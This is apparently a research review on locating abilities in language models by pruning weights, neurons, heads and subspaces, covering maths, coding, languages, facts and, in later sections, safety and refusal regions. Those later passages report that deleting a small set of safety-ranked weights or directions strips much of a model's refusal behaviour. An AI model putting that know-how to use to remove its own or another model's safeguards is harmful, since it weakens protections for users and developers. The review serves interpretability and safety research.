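Researchers have found parts of models whose removal hurts one ability, such as coding, arithmetic or a language, much more than the others. There is less reason to expect such parts for these abilities than for refusing requests. Models learn to refuse in a short final stage of training, mostly from data made for that purpose, whereas they learn coding, arithmetic and most of their languages earlier, together, from the same mixture of text.

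### Coding ability in early open models

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned language models from the OPT, Galactica and Pythia families, as well as RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words. They used code from GitHub as target data and general text with most of the code removed as retain data. They kept deleting feed-forward neurons until none remained, and every model's performance fell faster on code than on general text.

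In OPT-6.7B, accuracy fell by about 20% on general text when it fell by 80% on code. Perplexity showed a similar gap. At one point it had risen 64-fold on code but only doubled on general text. Because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss and 64 is 2⁶, the loss had risen six times as much on code as on general text.

Separating Python from programming in general was harder. Python shares many features, such as loops and function calls, with other programming languages. The retain data also contained some Python, so anything that hurt performance on Python was bound to lower the retained score a little.

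Capabilities separated most cleanly in image classifiers. The ability to recognise birds separated well from the ability to recognise other things. In another test, pruning reduced accuracy on pictures of rockets from 94% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes only fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. Image classes may be easier to separate than coding, because a picture of a rocket belongs to one class, while a program often includes English comments and arithmetic.

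Pochinkov and Schoots also compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons. An attention neuron is a single entry of the vector that a head computes before multiplying by its output matrix. The table shows the largest gap they found, in percentage points, between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
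| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons separated coding better in every model except Pythia, and deleting whole attention heads gave poorer results than deleting either kind of neuron. Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because it tends to make neurons duplicate each other's functions. The result suggests the opposite, but Pythia differs from the other models in other ways too.

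### Deleting five attention heads

Bair and colleagues got much stronger results from whole heads in newer models. They used six chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and deleted only five heads for each capability. They tested four capabilities:

- maths, with the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, a dataset that most studies of mathematical ability use
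- code, with short Python exercises
- swearing, by counting the swear words in answers to 12 prompts that ask for them
- rhyming, with 113 prompts.

The table shows the scores before and after deletion, averaged over three runs. The swearing score is the number of swear words produced, as a percentage of the number the intact model produced.

| Model | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
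| Llama-3.2-1B | 33 → 10 | 32 → 25 | 100 → 27 | 42 → 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 → 25 | 46 → 36 | 100 → 64 | 67 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 → 38 | 58 → 47 | 100 → 20 | 66 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 → 32 | 54 → 5 | 100 → 78 | 29 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 → 22 | 38 → 3 | 100 → 39 | 39 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46 → 23 | 36 → 0 | 100 → 67 | 57 → 27 |

The average score on four general tests of common sense, reading, science and knowledge never fell by more than 4 points, but the loss on a single test could be larger. Deleting the coding heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 80% to 71%, while the other three scores changed much less.

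Maths gave the most consistent results, with every model losing about half of its accuracy or more. The loss in coding accuracy depended on the model family, at about a fifth for the Llama models and over nine-tenths for the Qwen models. The nature of coding can't easily explain this difference, since both families faced the same exercises. Perhaps the pruned Qwen models could still program but no longer wrote their answers in the form the test requires. A second coding test would help to check this, but Bair and colleagues report one for these heads only in the Llama models, where accuracy fell by about 16 points in the 8B model and by 4 points or less in the smaller two.

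The swearing results varied most between runs. In Qwen2.5-14B, the number of swear words fell by an average of 33%, with a standard deviation of 30. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a single head removed 82% of them. The count would also fall if the model began to decline the requests, so a lower count doesn't show that the model had lost the vocabulary. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters. The share of its generated comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

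### What the maths heads do

In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for most of the damage to maths. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads in a study of how the same model does arithmetic. One usually attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The same heads turned up with two quite different methods, so they are much less likely to be an accident of the search.

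It also suggests that "maths heads" is too broad a description. A model without these heads may still be able to set out a solution but not bring the right numbers together. This would explain why deleting the heads found with word problems harmed plain arithmetic even more.

The result was different in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, where deleting the word-problem heads cut accuracy on word problems from 33% to 10% but accuracy on plain arithmetic only from 52% to 50%. The search found five heads using word problems and five using arithmetic, with no overlap between the two sets. In this model, "mathematics" seems to cover at least two abilities that rely on different heads.

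### Heads that many tasks need

Bair and colleagues excluded the universal heads, which several tasks depend on, from their main results. They found three or four in each Llama model, one in each of the two larger Qwen models, and none in the smallest. The next table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's scores changed when they deleted these heads one at a time. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| | Word problems | Coding (HumanEval) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Rhyming |
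|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 79 | 68 | 79 | 68 | 66 |
| Layer 0, head 31 deleted | −9 | −68 | −32 | −4 | −1 |
| Layer 1, head 29 deleted | −77 | −68 | −49 | −45 | +1 |
| Layer 1, head 31 deleted | −77 | −68 | −48 | 0 | +1 |

Deleting any one of the three reduced the coding score to zero. Without head 29 of layer 1, the model often repeated one sentence of its working on maths problems, and it answered every question in one set of coding exercises with the same function, a test for prime numbers.

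Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads support coherent question answering and text generation in general. They found that head 31 of layer 0 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Attention heads often attend heavily to this marker, and head 31 may help establish that pattern.

"Universal" is too strong a name, however, since removing any of the three heads left rhyming unaffected, and removing one of them left MMLU unaffected. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the universal head lowered scores by 45 points on coding and 20 on maths but only 2 on the general tests, so it could equally be called a coding and maths head. How Bair and colleagues separated universal heads from specific ones therefore affects how specific the remaining heads appear.

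### Does separation improve with size?

Bair and colleagues also argue that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, because deleting five heads lowers their scores by more points. Their figures only weakly support this. Llama-3.2-1B lost 69% of its accuracy on word problems and Llama-3.1-8B lost 52%. Among the Qwen models, the loss was 50% at 3 billion parameters, 73% at 7 billion and 51% at 14 billion. Five heads are a smaller share of the total in larger models, at 1% in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Relative to the share of heads deleted, the larger models are more localised than the raw losses suggest, but there is still no steady trend with size.

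A separate experiment gives better evidence that model size matters. It used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting five heads did not lower accuracy in any of the three subjects by much more than 3 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting a single head lowered accuracy on all three subjects and on MMLU to about the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than 2 points on average.

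This head is unlikely to hold the knowledge itself, because the model did as well as before on ARC, a set of science questions. Bair and colleagues think it handles the format that WMDP and MMLU share. They found two such heads in the 3B model and none in the 8B model. They suggest that small models rely on shared mechanisms, while larger ones develop more specialised heads. Pochinkov and Schoots also found that their method worked less well on smaller language models.

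### Single weights for maths

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for maths ability in individual weights. They used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three from the Llama family, one from Google's Gemma family, and Microsoft's Phi-1.5. They used Wanda to score every weight on maths word problems and again on general language tasks, then selected the weights that ranked high only for maths.

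Deleting the weights that ranked highly for maths but not for other abilities effectively ended the models' ability to solve word problems. It harmed reading comprehension and general knowledge about as much as deleting the same number of weights at random. When the deletion covered all the top-ranked maths weights, the models lost their other abilities too. Most of the weights that matter most for maths therefore also matter for other abilities, and maths can be removed separately only if these shared weights are kept.

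Christ and colleagues tried eight thresholds and reported the best one for each comparison, which makes the separation look somewhat better than it would at a typical threshold. Most of the effect remained even when they chose the weights using only one maths problem and one general example, though this did more damage to other abilities.

They also found that the maths weights are spread roughly evenly over the layers, and concluded that maths isn't concentrated in any part of the model. But their method takes the same percentage of top-ranked weights from every layer before subtracting, which produces some of that evenness. The even spread doesn't contradict the finding that two heads in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B are especially important.

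### Maths in four languages

*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method in English, German, French and Hindi. It used two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 4 billion. The problems were translated by machine.

Maths separated well from reading comprehension. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the weights that ranked in the top 1% for English maths but not in the top 1% for reading comprehension removed about 14 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. Accuracy on English word problems fell from 77% to under 2%, while the reading score fell from 45% to 43%. Guessing would score 25% on the reading test, which has four options per question, so the model lost about a tenth of its lead over guessing. Results in the other languages were similar. But reading comprehension was also the retain data, so this test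 can't reveal damage to abilities the method did not protect, such as coding.

Shomali and colleagues then deleted random portions of the selected weights. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the share they deleted, so no small group of weights caused it. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 in the 1B model raised its accuracy on English problems by up to 10%, mainly by correcting arithmetic. In one problem, the original model added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734, and the altered model got 694, with every other step unchanged. This fits the idea that the method finds weights for calculation more than for mathematical reasoning. Not every correction came from sound working, since in a German example the altered model gave the right answer after steps that didn't lead to it.

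If maths used the same weights in every language, the four sets should be nearly identical. Shomali and colleagues measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B at a threshold of 1%.

| Pair of languages | Overlap |
|---|---|
| German and French | 0.38 |
| English and French | 0.23 |
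| English and German | 0.22 |
| German and Hindi | 0.22 |
| French and Hindi | 0.21 |
| English and Hindi | 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 |

All the pairs overlap far more than they would by chance, but most weights in each pair are not shared. The overlap is highest in the middle layers. With a threshold of 10%, the English and German sets overlapped by 0.14 in the first layer, 0.26 in the eighth and 0.12 in the last. This makes sense if the early layers deal with the words of a particular language, the middle layers do more of the calculation, and the last layers turn the result back into words.

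English always had the most maths-specific weights and Hindi usually had the fewest, which roughly matches how well the models do maths in each language. Shomali and colleagues take this to mean that English maths has a more distributed and resilient circuit, but there may be a simpler explanation. The method takes the same number of top-ranked weights in each language and subtracts those that also rank high for general text. A larger remainder only means that maths and general text share fewer top-ranked weights in that language. In Hindi, both may depend heavily on weights for processing Hindi, which the subtraction removes.

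The difference in size also lowers the overlap with English. If one set is half as large as another, their Jaccard index can't be higher than 0.5, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Shomali and colleagues give this as one possible reason why Hindi overlaps more with German than with English. They also suggest that the model may have a shared region for maths in languages other than English. Deleting the weights chosen in one language and measuring maths performance in another would be a more direct test.

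### Is there a region for language itself?

In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. They trained the models further on six languages, added up each weight's SNIP score over that training, and deleted the highest-scoring weights, which they call a core linguistic region. Deleting 1% of the weights destroyed the models' performance in all 30 languages tested. Deleting 3% raised perplexity from below 20 to above 40,000 in all 11 languages in their main results, whereas deleting a random 3% raised it by less than a fifth.

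These weights are clearly essential, but they may not be specifically linguistic. There were no retain data, and a model that can't predict text will also fail at maths, coding and everything else. Christ and colleagues saw the same general collapse when they deleted top-ranked maths weights without excluding any. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) used a very different rule, choosing the 3% of weights that changed least during training on six languages. Disturbing those weights raised a Llama model's perplexity on German from 18 to more than 73,000. If different selection rules all lead to collapse, a collapse is weak evidence that any of them has found the region for language.

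Part of the damage comes from a few extremely large entries in the residual stream. When Zhang and colleagues reset a single weight that scales one of these entries in the 13B model, perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224. This doesn't mean that the weight contains the model's knowledge of language. They therefore repeated some of their deletions while sparing the two most extreme entries. Deleting the weights for the top three entries then raised perplexity to 78 instead of 37,344, but deleting those for the top ten still caused a complete collapse. The extreme entries explain why such a small deletion can do so much harm, but other weights in the region also matter.

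The best evidence that languages share these weights comes from retraining. Zhang and colleagues deleted the top 1% in the 7B model and then trained it on Chinese. When they held the deleted weights at zero, 50,000 samples brought Chinese perplexity down to 9 but left English perplexity above 12,000. When they let the deleted weights change, 2,000 Chinese samples restored both languages almost completely. The weights must therefore do something that both languages need, although this might be as basic as keeping the model's internal values at the right scale.

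Individual languages separate better. For each of the six languages, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of weights and excluded any that also appeared in the sets for the other five. Deleting the Russian weights from the 7B model raised perplexity on Russian from 12 to 41 and on Ukrainian from 9 to 23. Perplexity rose by less than 10% in the other nine languages they list. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related and both use the Cyrillic alphabet, so these weights might deal with grammar, vocabulary or just the letters. A Slavic language that uses the Latin alphabet, such as Polish, would be a good test.

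Their evidence from exam questions is weaker. After they deleted the Arabic weights, accuracy on an Arabic exam fell from 25.6% to 1.5%, while deleting the Vietnamese weights had no such effect. However, they had left out every question whose correct answer was A, and the pruned model had become much more likely to answer A. The original score was also close to chance for questions with four or five options. The deletion changed how the model answered Arabic questions, but these results don't show that it lost knowledge.

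### Capabilities compared with single facts

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can locate capabilities inside a model but not individual facts. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 simple facts four times each, then tried to locate the facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using three existing methods. If each fact had its own place in the model, a method should select mostly the same parts however the fact is worded. But the parts each method selected for different wordings of a fact overlapped by at most 37%.

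Setting the neurons selected as the location of the facts to zero made the right answer less likely in 72% of cases, but doing the same to random neurons made it less likely in 83%. This is strong evidence against that method of locating facts, though another method might still succeed.

To locate capabilities, Huang and colleagues averaged a gradient-based score over a whole dataset and selected the feed-forward neurons with the most extreme averages. In Llama-2-7B, this method selected 0.14% of neurons for maths word problems. When they split the problems in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96%.

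The contrast between 37% and 96% is less informative than it looks. Each half of the maths data contained about 800 problems, and averaging over that many removes most of the noise, whereas the methods for facts used only one sentence. A stable selection could also consist of neurons that are active on nearly any text.

The deletion results suggest that this is at least partly what happened. The table shows the change in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in percentage points, after Huang and colleagues deleted the neurons they chose using each dataset.

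| Neurons chosen with | Recognising emotions | Judging film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | −16 | −37 | −4 |
| Texts labelled by emotion | −14 | −36 | −6 |
| Code | −16 | −3 | −8 |

Deleting the maths neurons harmed emotion recognition slightly more than deleting the emotion neurons did. The effect on maths is unknown, because the intact model solved none of the word problems in this test. The only clear contrast is on the film reviews, where deleting the coding neurons did little harm to performance.

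A training experiment also counts against the idea that these neurons are necessary for maths. Huang and colleagues deleted the located neurons and trained the rest of the model on word problems. After ten passes through the data, it solved 25% of them. Training only the located neurons in an intact model gave 26%. The model could evidently learn the task without these neurons, though training them alone worked about as well, even though they are only a fraction of a percent of the total.

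### Capability, training or method?

The evidence for separability is strongest for arithmetic. Studies that deleted heads and studies that deleted weights both found parts that arithmetic depends on, in several model families, and Fu and colleagues suppressed it with a trained low-rank change that barely affected ordinary text. Arithmetic may also be more fragile than other abilities. When Bair and colleagues deleted five heads at random from Llama-3.1-8B, performance fell most on word problems. When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions that memorised text relies on, maths performance fell by about a third, although they weren't targeting it.

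The way researchers score word problems exaggerates this fragility. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each step right 94% of the time. It will solve 0.94⁴, or 78%, of such problems. If a deletion lowers its accuracy on each step to 78%, it will solve only 37%. A loss of 16 points per step becomes a loss of 41 points on the test, which is about what Llama-3.1-8B lost. Most of the general tests require only one choice per question, so they don't magnify damage this way. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on plain arithmetic, which takes one short calculation per question, fell even more.

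Differences in scoring may also help explain why Pochinkov and Schoots got poor results from deleting heads while Bair and colleagues got good ones. Pochinkov and Schoots measured how often a model predicted the next token of a code file, and many of those tokens are easy to predict, whereas a programming exercise gives no credit for a program that is nearly right. The two teams also used different models, so nobody can yet say that one size of unit is best for all capabilities. The natural unit might be larger than a head. In the newer models, several heads share the same key and value matrices, and three of the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B belong to one such group.

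Training probably also affects how well these capabilities separate, since removing coding heads affected Llama and Qwen so differently. The models differ in data, size and architecture, so comparing them after training can't isolate the cause.

The choice of retain data may matter most. Without any, the top-ranked weights for maths or for six languages are weights that the whole model needs. With general text as retain data, maths separates well from general text, but this is weak evidence about whether it separates from coding. To test that, researchers would need to delete the maths parts and test coding, then delete the coding parts and test maths. The four general tests that Bair and colleagues averaged don't directly measure maths or coding.

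## How much do the regions overlap?

Researchers can also compare two regions directly by counting the parts they share. If coding and arithmetic relied on entirely different weights, their regions would share none. This comparison needs no further deletions, but to interpret it, researchers have to know how much overlap to expect by chance and whether two capabilities that share a part also depend on each other.

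### Overlap between sets of weights

For weights, the usual measure is again the Jaccard index. Suppose each set is a random share p of all the weights. A weight is in both sets with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected index is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of weights in each set | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.000005 |
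| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An index of 0.1 is about four times the chance level for two 5% sets, but slightly below it for two 20% sets. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) pruned two models that take images and text, once with a safety prompt and once with a general prompt, and compared the deleted weights. The overlap was about 50% to 75% and tended to rise as more weights were deleted. But the chance level also rises, from 0.11 when 20% of the weights are deleted to 0.33 when half are, so random deletion would produce part of this trend.

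The chance level is too low a baseline, because SNIP and Wanda favour large weights on any dataset. If two unrelated capabilities both draw their top 5% at random from the largest fifth of the weights, each set takes a quarter of that fifth. The expected index is then 0.25 / 1.75 = 0.14, compared with 0.026 if they drew from all the weights. A better baseline is the overlap with the weights for an unrelated capability. Orgad and colleagues, for example, compared their sets for different kinds of harm with a set for trivia.

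Subtracting the retain weights can lower the overlap index. If researchers remove the same general-purpose weights from two regions before comparing them, the index leaves out everything the two capabilities share through those weights. A low index therefore doesn't show that the capabilities have little in common.

### Overlap between subspaces

Directions need a different measure, because two directions can partly coincide. Let the columns of U and V be directions of length one, at right angles to each other within each matrix, and let k_U and k_V be the number of columns. The subspace similarity is

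similarity = ‖UᵀV‖² / min(k_U, k_V)

Each entry of UᵀV is the cosine of the angle between one direction from U and one from V, and ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared cosines. The similarity is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the smaller one lies inside the larger. For the single directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the similarity is 0.64. Reversing either direction gives the same similarity, because squaring removes the sign.

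On average, a random direction in a space of d dimensions has a share k/d of its squared length inside any given subspace of k dimensions. The expected similarity of two random subspaces is therefore

max(k_U, k_V) / d

The expected similarity of two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is 0.024 if each has 100 dimensions and 0.5 if each has 2,048. In three-dimensional space, two planes through the same point always share a line, so their similarity is at least 0.5. For random planes, it averages 0.67.

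### Safety and general ability, layer by layer

Wei and colleagues applied both measures to every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared the 5% of weights with the highest SNIP scores for safety to the 5% with the highest scores for general ability. They also compared the 100 strongest ActSVD directions for each. By both measures, the safety and general-ability regions overlapped less in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. The Jaccard index also peaked sharply in certain layers, where the two sets shared many weights.

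The agreement between the measures is reassuring because SNIP uses the gradient of the loss, while ActSVD uses only a layer's outputs. However, the chance level for directions differs slightly between the two kinds of block. Two of the three feed-forward matrices in this model have 11,008 outputs instead of 4,096, which lowers the expected similarity from 0.024 to 0.009. Comparing weights avoids this problem, because taking 5% of each row gives the same chance level in any matrix.

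Wei and colleagues measured this overlap before subtracting anything, so it helps explain why deleting their top-ranked safety weights also damaged general ability.

### Looking for safety in weight updates

The strongest evidence for entanglement comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which studies updates, meaning the weights after training minus the weights before. Several proposed defences assume that the update from safety training points along directions specific to safety. If it did, a developer could fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then remove only the part of the new update that makes the model less safe.

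Ponkshe and colleagues used two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and compared several updates:

- the alignment update, from the base model to the developer's own chat version
- a safety update, from training the base model on answers labelled as safe
- a useful update, from 20,000 maths problems
- a harmful update, from 4,000 unsafe answers
- a contaminated update, from maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples.

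In the first test, they used SVD to find the strongest output directions of the alignment update in each matrix. They then kept only the part of the useful or harmful update that lay along those directions and added it to the chat model. As controls, they repeated this with randomly selected directions from the alignment update and with directions from a random matrix.

The share of an update's squared size that survived grew in proportion to the number of directions kept, and it was the same for strong and random directions. So neither the useful nor the harmful update was concentrated along the alignment directions. However, the surviving parts differed in their effects. The table shows results with half of the directions kept, along with the random-matrix control. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's rating from 1 to 5.

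| Chat model | Maths accuracy, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half | Harm score, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
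| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The strongest directions preserved more of the maths gain than random ones did, and also more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions. However, the gap between the strongest and random directions was wider for harm than for maths in Llama-2-7B and all three Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half kept 52% of the rise in harm and the random half kept 25%, compared with about 60% and 50% of the maths gain. This is only a hint that the alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety, because accuracy and a judge's ratings aren't on the same scale and the differences in accuracy are small.

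In the second test, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove harm from the contaminated update, which had raised Llama-2-7B's maths accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. They removed the part of the update that lay along the strongest alignment directions, removing more directions each time. Maths accuracy and harm fell together. Removing the strongest directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions had no advantage.

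Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether any other subspace might be specific to safety, by measuring the overlap between pairs of updates. Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than other pairs. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but this pair never overlapped most in any layer of any model. For the chat models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. One possible reason is that both came from training the same chat model with the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much more extensive training. That explanation doesn't work for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had safety-trained themselves, where the useful update overlapped most with the safety update.

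Projecting a single layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not separate safety from learning either, and the results were similar when the safety training used direct preference optimisation. MMLU scores stayed nearly constant in the two Qwen models tested on it, so a general loss of ability can't explain the changes in harm.

The main weakness is the choice of updates. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse, so the strongest directions of that update are unlikely to be specific to safety. The safety update should be a purer test, but the training behind it lowered Llama-2-7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat version scores 1.74. The resulting model is still mostly unsafe, so it is a weak test of whether safety directions exist.

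Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations from maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The activations from maths and harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more than those from the two harmful sets did. But two groups of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart, just as points on the left and right halves of a sheet of paper lie in the same plane. Wei and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish harmful from harmless requests using one attention head. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions strongly control refusal in a particular model, but they claim that such directions don't form a stable subspace that encodes only safety.

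### How single weights can separate when subspaces don't

These results seem to conflict with those of Orgad and colleagues, who removed much of a model's ability to write harmful answers by deleting about 0.0005% of its weights. But Ponkshe and colleagues looked for where training had changed the model most, while Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights the trained model needed for one behaviour. A behaviour may not depend on the largest changes.

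Suppose training raises every weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by 0.01, which makes the model more polite, and raises one weight by a further 1, which makes it refuse harmful requests. Taken separately, these changes have singular values of 10 and 1. Ranking directions by singular value therefore puts politeness first, and removing the top direction leaves most of the refusal change in place. A score based on refusals could still pick out that one weight.

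The overlap a study finds also depends on whether it excludes the weights or directions used for general ability. Orgad and colleagues excluded every weight that ranked high for general ability, but Ponkshe and colleagues did not remove general-purpose directions from their alignment subspace. Wei and colleagues also worked with directions, and once they protected the general-purpose ones, they could remove much of a model's safety with little loss of general ability. So the difference between weights and directions can't fully explain why the results differ.

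The amount of overlap probably also depends on the size of the unit. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) points out that projecting out a direction changes all the parameters that share it together, while a method that works on individual coefficients can change each one separately. A few weights can be specific to one behaviour even if every strong direction that includes them also affects other behaviours.

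*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) appears to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues more directly. It examined gradients rather than whole updates and found that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many. It also reports that the two often conflict, so a step that improves the task makes the model less safe. Gradients at right angles can't conflict this way, so the conflict is a form of overlap. Subspace similarity can't distinguish conflict from cooperation because it squares the cosines, which discards their signs.

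Both teams' main findings can therefore be true. Orgad and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that harmful behaviour can't be separated from everything else a model does. Ponkshe and colleagues give good reason to doubt defences that filter updates by their strongest directions.

### Shared steps

The regions overlap partly because different capabilities share steps. To refuse a harmful request, a model must understand it and write a suitable reply, and it must do the same to answer a harmless question. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* therefore counts identifying what a request means as part of a model's general usefulness.

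If this is right, the weights for understanding requests should rank high for both safety and general ability, and subtraction should leave mainly the weights for deciding to refuse. A safety region found by subtraction would include only the part of the refusal process that other abilities don't use.

Capabilities can also use the same neurons in different ways. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained models separately for safety and for helpfulness, and found that the neurons that mattered for one tended to matter for the other. It then copied the activations of these shared neurons from one model to the other. In one case, giving the safety-trained model the helpful model's activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points but also raised its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying the other way lowered helpfulness by 3.5 and harmfulness by 12.9. Deleting these neurons couldn't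 separate safety from helpfulness, because both depend on the same neurons with different activations.

### More features than neurons

Polysemantic neurons are another source of overlap. One explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

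Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give a simpler case with three features in two dimensions. Suppose two neurons have to represent whether a text contains code, a sum or French:

- code is stored as (1, 0)
- a sum is stored as (−0.5, 0.87)
- French is stored as (−0.5, −0.87).

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with its direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only code is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network reads 1 for code and 0 for the others. This works when only one feature is active, but if all three are equally active, they add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

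The next table shows how strongly the network reads each feature when it is the only one present, after different deletions.

| | Code | Sum | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron deleted | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second neuron deleted | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direction for sums removed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Deleting the first neuron removes code but weakens the other two features. Deleting the second leaves code intact but makes sums and French indistinguishable, because activating either one now gives a reading of 0.25 for both. Neither neuron represents only sums. Removing the direction for sums works better, but still weakens code and French by a quarter each.

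Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The features then share all their neurons, but their directions don't overlap, so removing one direction leaves the other feature untouched. With superposition, some overlap remains whichever directions are chosen.

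The overlap between any two features can still be very small in a wide layer. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest cosine between any two, ignoring its sign, must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

This gives 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, but only 0.015 for 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions. Superposition therefore makes it unlikely that one capability can be removed with no effect on others, but it doesn't by itself explain why two particular capabilities would overlap heavily. Elhage and colleagues also say it is unclear how far results from such small networks apply to real ones.

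### When separate regions depend on each other

Two regions can share almost no weights and still affect each other's capabilities. Orgad and colleagues chose sets of weights for four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and recognising that it is. The Jaccard index was below 0.033 for every pair. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.033 means they share about 6% of their weights. The sets are therefore mostly different, although a 6% overlap is thousands of times more than chance would give for sets this small.

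Deleting one set of weights nevertheless affected other abilities. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the refusal weights from Llama-3.1-8B, the score for its explanations of harm dropped from 4.6 to 3.0 on a 5-point scale, and the share of harmless requests it called harmful rose from 2% to 39%. In Qwen2.5-14B, deleting the explanation weights raised the harm score under a jailbreak from 0.17 to 0.51. The researchers suspect that some of the explanation weights also support refusal, even though they aren't among the most important weights for it.

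A cut-off can easily hide a connection between two regions. If each region contains the top 1% of weights, a weight that ranks 0.9% from the top for explaining and 1.1% from the top for refusing counts as unshared. Regions can also depend on each other because one comes earlier in the computation. Suppose one set of weights detects that a request is harmful and another uses the result to write a refusal. Even if the two sets share no weights, deleting the first would stop the refusals.

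Low overlap also doesn't show that two regions have different functions. A circuit is a set of connections that can perform a task while the rest of the network is disabled. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes cases in which two circuits overlap very little, but each performs the same task nearly as well as the full model.

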